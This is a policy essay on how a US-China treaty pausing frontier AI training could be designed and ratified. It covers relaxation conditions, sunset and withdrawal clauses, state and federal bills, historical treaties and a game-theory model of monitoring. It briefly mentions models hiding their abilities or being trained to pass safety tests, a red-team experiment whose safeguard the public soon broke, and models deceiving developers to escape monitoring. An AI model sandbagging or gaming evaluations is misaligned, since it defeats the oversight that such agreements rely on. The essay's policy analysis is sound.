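Finke assumes a cap on the computing power used in training, which the parties would raise in steps. He calls the event that allows each increase a relaxation condition, and judges possible conditions by four standards. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has fallen. A verifiable one leaves no room for argument about whether it has been met. The third standard is how much freedom a condition leaves each country to decide for itself, and the fourth is whether it has worked in earlier agreements. His grades on the first three show how hard it is to meet them all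 at once.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| A country withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and public preparations have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium |

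Conditions that accurately track safety are usually hard to verify, because the things that make AI safe are hard to measure. A date is easy to check but doesn't measure danger. "Models are safe enough" describes the right goal, but American and Chinese officials could argue for years about whether it had been met. Companies would also work hard to satisfy the wording of a condition, regardless of its purpose.

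Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues that shows how a precise test can mislead. Zou and colleagues paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had found a way to make it fail on all ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that lifted its limits after the first result would have relied on a safeguard that was about to fail.

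A council of experts could consider more evidence than any single test provides. But a government that weighed the risks differently would see the council's decisions as a loss of sovereignty. Senators who object to foreigners deciding what Americans may build certainly would.

Finke proposes postponing the hardest decision. The cap would apply for five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties still disagreed at the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

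This plan lets governments start before scientists agree on what "safe" means, but it favours whoever wants the limits to end. An extension needs everyone's agreement, so a single government could end the pause by rejecting every proposed condition. Domestic opponents of the pause would know the expiry date years ahead. The cap would also weaken over time, as Finke acknowledges. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, a run using the full cap at the end of the fifth year could achieve what would have taken 32 times the cap at the start.

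His grades are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. For example, he rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable but also notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

### A sunset date, a capability trigger or a withdrawal notice

| Clause | Votes it might gain | What it might invite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset date, on which the limits lapse | Senators and companies that would accept only a short pause | Stockpiling chips and preparing training runs for the day after |
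| Capability trigger, which changes the limits when models reach a set level of ability or safety | Senators who want limits to follow the evidence | Hiding abilities, or training a model to pass the test |
| Withdrawal notice, after which a country is free to leave | Defenders of sovereignty and the armed forces | Secret preparation before giving notice, and threats to leave |

A sunset date can gain votes without changing anyone's opinion of AI. In the invented Senate, 80 senators would accept a three-month pause but only 60 would accept six months, seven short of the 67 needed for a treaty. Suppose the treaty lasted three months and a simple majority could renew it once for another three. If senators judged the treaty only by its first period, it would pass with 80 votes, and 60 would later vote to renew it. The country would get a six-month pause even though the Senate would have rejected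 a six-month treaty.

The 20 senators who wanted no more than three months would probably anticipate this and vote no. Supporters could win them back by requiring 67 votes for the renewal, but then the renewal would fail. The renewal rule therefore matters as much as the date. New START allowed one extension of up to five years, and in 2021 the two presidents used it without another Senate vote. Senators had accepted that possibility when they approved the treaty, perhaps because its limits were familiar and cost private companies little.

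A capability trigger can tighten limits once a model can, say, carry out cyber attacks alone, but developers then gain by making their models look weaker than they are. A trigger can also relax limits once models pass safety tests, which rewards developers for training to the tests. Independent evaluators would help with both problems, but they would need deep access to the models, which companies and security agencies resist. A trigger might also lose the votes of senators who can't tell in advance how long the limits would last.

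Withdrawal clauses are standard in arms control, and a senator worried about sovereignty would probably insist on one. The difficult choice is how much notice to require. Finke proposes four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants the parties to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months.

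Short notice also helps a government that plans to cheat. Suppose China secretly built a large data centre, gave four months' notice and began training when the notice ran out. If the United States had no spare capacity and needed twelve months to build its own, it would start eight months behind. With twelve months' notice, both could start at the same time. American hawks might still prefer four months, so that the United States could leave quickly if it discovered Chinese cheating.

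Negotiators could answer that fear without shortening the notice period for everyone. The Vienna Convention already lets one party to a two-country treaty suspend or end it after a serious violation by the other. An AI agreement could list serious violations, such as an undeclared training run above the cap, and let the injured country suspend its own limits within days. Washington would still need evidence it was willing to show other governments, and intelligence agencies often prefer to keep such evidence secret.

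## The order of steps

Supporters of an AI agreement also have to decide what to do first. A domestic law, a round of technical talks or a promise from companies might make a treaty easier to approve later. But each takes time, and companies keep training larger models in the meantime.

| First step | Reasoning behind it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | It creates the powers and information that a treaty would need | Opponents say that the United States is restraining itself alone |
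| Parallel national measures | Each country acts for its own safety, so nobody has to ratify a joint text | Neither country can count on the other's restraint |
| Technical talks ordered by Congress | Experts work out how to test and verify before politicians bargain | The president can ignore the order |
| Company commitments | Companies can act within weeks and show that limits are bearable | Antitrust suits, and rivals that refuse |
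| Binding treaty | Companies and armed forces will accept limits only if the rival is bound too | One lost vote can block it for years |
| Waiting for a crisis | An accident could change votes that arguments can't | The accident could be the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent |

### Domestic law first

An AI treaty would need an American agency with power over frontier developers, regular reports of serious incidents, and auditors who know how an AI laboratory works. Three states have passed laws that begin to provide some of this. California's SB 53 makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules and creates an oversight office, and Illinois will require annual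 independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so a federal law modelled on them should meet less industry resistance.

None of these laws limits the size of a training run, and the Constitution forbids states to make treaties. But writing them has led some politicians to want to go further. In September the lawmakers who wrote the three laws called on AI companies to agree to slow down under independent verification (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

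In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, which would apply much of this nationwide. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. American and Chinese officials could start from a similar definition when deciding which incidents to report to each other.

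The bill would be much less useful for enforcing a pause. A model would pass its test if the expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk, so a very profitable model could pass despite considerable danger. The commerce secretary could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes this as the only way a federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so if better methods made a run of 10²⁵ operations just as dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

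Progress has been slow. The bill began as part of a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The draft would also have stopped states, for three years, from regulating how companies build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed for frontier safety, but thought this clause made it worse than nothing. A Republican legislator from Utah told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith (2026) reported in December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

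On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She will have to reintroduce the bill anyway, because it lapses when the new Congress meets in January. A Democratic House could then pass a stronger version. But a law passed on party lines would create an agency without building the support a treaty would need from at least 11 Republican senators.

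### Parallel measures and mandated talks

Some China specialists would rather not seek a joint text yet. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and would treat any as a bonus. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to compare methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens.

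MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want US-China talks to be a regular exchange between technical experts, without trading concessions. They would consider red lines and limits on releasing models only after a gradual process had restored some trust. They reject the view of former Biden official Chris McGuire that the talks should aim for agreements constraining China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American AI.

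This approach is attractive at home because nobody has to ratify anything and both proposals keep chip export controls out of the talks, which would avoid a fight with senators such as Tom Cotton and Elizabeth Warren. It also has a precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of the short-range nuclear weapons that the United States kept abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. There was no treaty or vote, but there were also no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

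Parallel action suits measures that a country would want even if its rival did nothing, such as testing models for help with biological weapons. But much of a pause's value to each country depends on the other one pausing too. A Chinese official's account of how Beijing tests models would not reassure a senator who fears losing the lead. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

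Representatives Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, a California independent, want Congress to order talks aimed at a binding agreement. Liccardo's office announced their bill on 22 September, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate safeguards on testing, audits, incident reports and verification, and to set up a government hotline. It would also remove legal barriers that keep American safety experts from talking to Chinese ones, and authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. Liccardo argues that "a lot of technical work must begin now", before political leaders can usefully meet.

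The bill addresses some likely objections. It would bar participants from sharing trade secrets or anything that would help China copy an American model, which was Senator Richard Blumenthal's main worry about a dialogue. The State and Commerce departments would report to Congress every month. But presidents have long claimed sole control over negotiations with foreign governments and tend to treat orders from Congress about them as advice. Congress would also have to appropriate the money that the bill authorises. The bill would most help a president who already wanted an agreement, or one who was undecided and could use the experts' work later.

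Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework combines domestic and foreign steps. It pairs mandatory federal standards and independent audits before release with a crisis channel to Beijing, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. The domestic steps could go ahead if the foreign one stalled, and vice versa.

### Starting with companies, a treaty or an accident

Company commitments are the quickest first step, since a company can admit outside evaluators without anyone's permission. A joint slowdown of the kind Dario Amodei proposed needs rivals to agree and courts to allow it. Separate commitments by each company could still show legislators what inspections cost and which secrets they put at risk, as trial inspections of chemical plants did in the 1980s.

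The 17 senators who wrote to Trump in September wanted a formal agreement with China as soon as he could negotiate one. The case for signing a treaty first is that domestic limits look like surrender until the rival accepts them too. This order has often worked in arms control because governments own the missiles and can remove them without passing a law to regulate anyone. But AI developers are private companies, so if a treaty came first, the United States would be bound, or waiting to be bound, while Congress argued about how to restrain the companies.

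People who would wait for a crisis can point to how much has already changed. According to Bullock, the White House dismissed AI's national security risks for months, then changed its stance after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. Members of both parties floated proposals after the summer's cyber incidents (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December.

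A crisis produces an agreement fastest when someone has already done the drafting. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify each other of such accidents. Negotiators could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. But the convention only covers sharing information. An AI pause would be closer to a limit on nuclear power itself, which governments did not agree to in those five months.

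### Ozone: ten years of preparation

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that grew out of domestic steps. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that the Environmental Protection Agency could act without waiting for proof of harm. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use.

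In 1980 the EPA proposed the next step, limiting other uses of CFCs, and the companies that made and used them formed an alliance to oppose it. The proposal stalled under President Ronald Reagan, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes.

A lawsuit and a scientific discovery revived the threat of regulation. An environmental group sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to use its powers, and the settlement set a deadline of November 1987 for a decision. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. American companies now had to worry about domestic limits that their foreign competitors would escape. In September 1986 the industry alliance, and then DuPont, endorsed international limits.

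Some officials still resisted, including Interior Secretary Donald Hodel. But in June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to seek a strong agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, promising to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The Senate approved the protocol in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

When senators approved the treaty, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could tolerate it but had not yet agreed to give them up. Ten days before the vote, its chairman told senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. The day after the vote, an expert panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

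The protocol made it easy to build on that change. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the cuts for chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members without another ratification. An AI agreement could start with a modest cap and tighten it the same way, if senators were willing to approve a treaty whose limits other countries could help change.

### Climate: a signature without consent

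The Clinton administration also tried to start with domestic law on climate change, proposing a tax on the energy content of fuels in 1993. The House narrowly passed it, but the Senate wouldn't, and Congress settled for a small increase in the petrol tax. When negotiations on a climate protocol began two years later, the United States had no law limiting carbon dioxide, and governments had already agreed in Berlin that the new limits would apply only to developed countries.

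On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It advised Clinton not to sign any protocol that limited American emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period, or any that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution, which left room to argue about what developing countries would have to promise.

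In Kyoto in December 1997, American negotiators agreed to cut emissions to 7 per cent below 1990 levels, while developing countries accepted no limits. Clinton signed the protocol in November 1998 but said he would not send it to the Senate until important developing countries took part. They didn't, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In the meantime, signing first had made domestic action harder, because Congress had forbidden the EPA to spend money on rules to carry out the protocol before the Senate approved it.

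The order of steps doesn't fully explain the different outcomes, because the ozone treaty would have been easier in any order. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and only a few companies made them. Fossil fuels powered most of the American economy, and the defeat of the energy tax suggests that Clinton couldn't have passed a domestic law first even if he had waited.

A pause on frontier AI training would bind only a few companies, just as only a few made CFCs, but the next model is as central to their business as oil is to an oil company's. A pause that bound both the United States and China would at least avoid the objection that united the Senate in 1997. A domestic pause with no Chinese counterpart, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would face that objection.

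### Giving Congress a role before signature

Clinton's negotiators knew what the Senate wanted and signed something else. The procedure Congress created in 1974 for trade agreements is meant to prevent this. In the 2015 version, Congress set out what it wanted from trade agreements. The president had to notify Congress 90 days before starting talks and 90 days before signing, and publish the text 60 days before signing. In return, both houses promised to vote on the result by a deadline and without amendments. Senate debate was limited to 20 hours, so opponents could not filibuster and a simple majority was enough.

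Congress could do the same for AI. It might require that a pause last no more than six months, bind China equally and include inspections. In the invented Senate, a six-month pause has 60 votes, too few for a treaty but more than enough to pass under this procedure.

Supporters would first have to pass the law that creates the procedure, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Even then, the promise of a vote by a deadline isn't absolute, because each house can change its own rules. In 2008 the House suspended the deadline for a trade agreement with Colombia. Congress gave President Barack Obama this authority in 2015, and he signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, the next year. But opposition had grown so much that he never asked Congress to vote on it. The procedure has been unavailable for new trade agreements since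 the authority expired in July 2021.

Senators can also watch the negotiations. By 1985 the Senate had still not voted on three nuclear treaties from the 1970s, so its party leaders created the Senate Arms Control Observer Group. Its members, who included sceptics, received regular briefings and travelled to Geneva to meet the negotiators. They could object while the text could still change, and then explain the treaty to colleagues. The Senate later approved the INF Treaty and the first START treaty with a handful of votes against each, though the end of the Cold War mattered more to the second vote.

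Observers don't always become supporters. Hagel went to Kyoto and opposed the protocol when he returned. Jon Kyl travelled to Geneva during the New START talks and still voted against the treaty, though the administration learned from his early involvement what he wanted.

No such group exists for AI. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November to advise Congress when an AI system fails. The caucus could provide observers for talks with China, but House members don't vote on treaties, so the Senate would need its own group. Senators from the Foreign Relations, Armed Services, Intelligence and Commerce committees would all have a claim to join. Some incoming House committee leaders are already resisting a select panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

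### Whose ratification starts the agreement?

A treaty can have the Senate's consent and still not take effect, depending on its entry-into-force rule. The nuclear test ban treaty has one of the strictest rules, requiring ratification by all 44 states that helped negotiate it and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted this rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to the pressure and refused to sign.

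The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each can argue that its ratification would have no effect until the others ratify too. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but on-site inspections can't begin until it enters into force.

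Other treaties can take effect before every member has ratified. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world CFC use. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including developed ones responsible for 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States left, Kyoto could not meet the emissions requirement without Russia, which used its position to win European support for joining the World Trade Organization. Kyoto took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

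An entry-into-force rule can also put pressure on the Senate. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. It reached that number in October 1996 without the United States and was due to take effect on 29 April 1997. If the Senate had not acted by then, American companies would have faced trade restrictions and the United States would have had no seat on the council overseeing inspections. The Senate approved the treaty five days before the deadline.

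A US-China pause can't use that kind of pressure, because it can't begin without both countries. But the agreement could give other chip-producing countries an incentive to ratify. If it took effect once Washington and Beijing ratified it, and restricted chip sales to countries outside it, those that delayed would lose trade. If every country with advanced data centres had to ratify before the pause began, any one of them could block it.

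### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long a pause could last. Gan supposes that two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, because it currently learns a great deal from the leader and would learn less as it caught up.

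Each month of the pause shortens the time the follower would need to catch up in secret. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. After a year of honest compliance the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would be the same. Gan calls this catch-up time the response window, because the leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

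The countries pay for monitoring, which catches a secret programme on average *m* times a month. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheat gets if it is caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

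This simplifies to *m* × *w* ≥ 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (limit 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
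| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches the limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating but would cost more than the agreement is worth.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation would last only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would instead extend cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and verified it, they would value the pause more, and it could last 25.5 months.

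Gan presents 18.9 months as an illustration, since nobody has measured the payoffs or the monitoring cost. Gan also counts any moment when the follower passes the paused leader as a decisive loss, although in Gan's own example a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. The monitoring cost includes only money and effort, and leaves out the secrets that inspections expose, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

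Legislators would probably demand more monitoring than the model's minimum, which gives only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet on average, but few senators would call it effective verification. If they insisted on 80 per cent, as in the earlier invented example, the monitoring would cost about 3.6 on the first day, more than twice the limit. On Gan's numbers, that standard would rule out an agreement that both governments had reason to keep.

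Despite these doubts, if chips keep accumulating during a pause, either side can break out faster later. Limits on chip production would slow that accumulation, which is a reason to include them even though Nvidia and its suppliers would then oppose the agreement.

### How long can preparation take?

The Senate approved New START about eight months after the presidents signed it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention about 51 months after signature. Gan's 18.9 months start when the pause begins, not when the treaty is signed. If both countries kept training models until ratification, even a 51-month wait for Senate approval would use up none of the 18.9 months.

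The comparison matters if the pause begins at signature, which governments might want if they thought the danger was urgent. If the Senate took as long to approve the agreement as it did New START, a little over ten months of supportable pause would remain after the vote. If it took as long as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the supportable pause would end more than two and a half years before the vote.

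Work left until after the pause begins also uses up part of the pause. Congress took 18 months to pass the implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a pause began on ratification and American inspections had to wait that long for a similar law, inspectors would arrive just as cooperation stopped being worthwhile in Gan's example. A vote to renew the pause would also take place during the pause, as the case for trusting the other side weakened.

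Domestic law, verification research, trial inspections and negotiating authority are therefore most useful before the pause. Each removes a task that would otherwise fall inside the window, and some also lengthen the window by cutting the cost of monitoring. They would have some value even if no treaty followed. More dialogue meetings don't have the same effect unless they settle something that inspectors or legislators will need, such as which incidents count.

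Taking time to prepare has a drawback if the rival is catching up in the meantime. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the standard monitoring cost, no agreement would then be possible, even on the first day. American officials who expect China to close the gap in chips have a reason to hurry, while those who expect export controls to preserve the gap can take more time to prepare.

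The best order also depends on how soon the danger arrives. The ozone treaty took ten years from the spray-can ban to the Senate's vote, and the damage built up slowly enough to allow that. Amodei's September 2026 warning about AI agents covered only the next six to twelve months. If Trump and Xi signed a treaty on 1 January 2027 and the Senate moved as fast as it did on New START, it would consent in mid-September, just after that period ended. Anyone who shares Amodei's estimate therefore can't rely on a treaty to cover the first year, and would need companies or an emergency law to slow development while the Senate deliberated. If the danger is five years away, there is time to build the agency and train the inspectors first.
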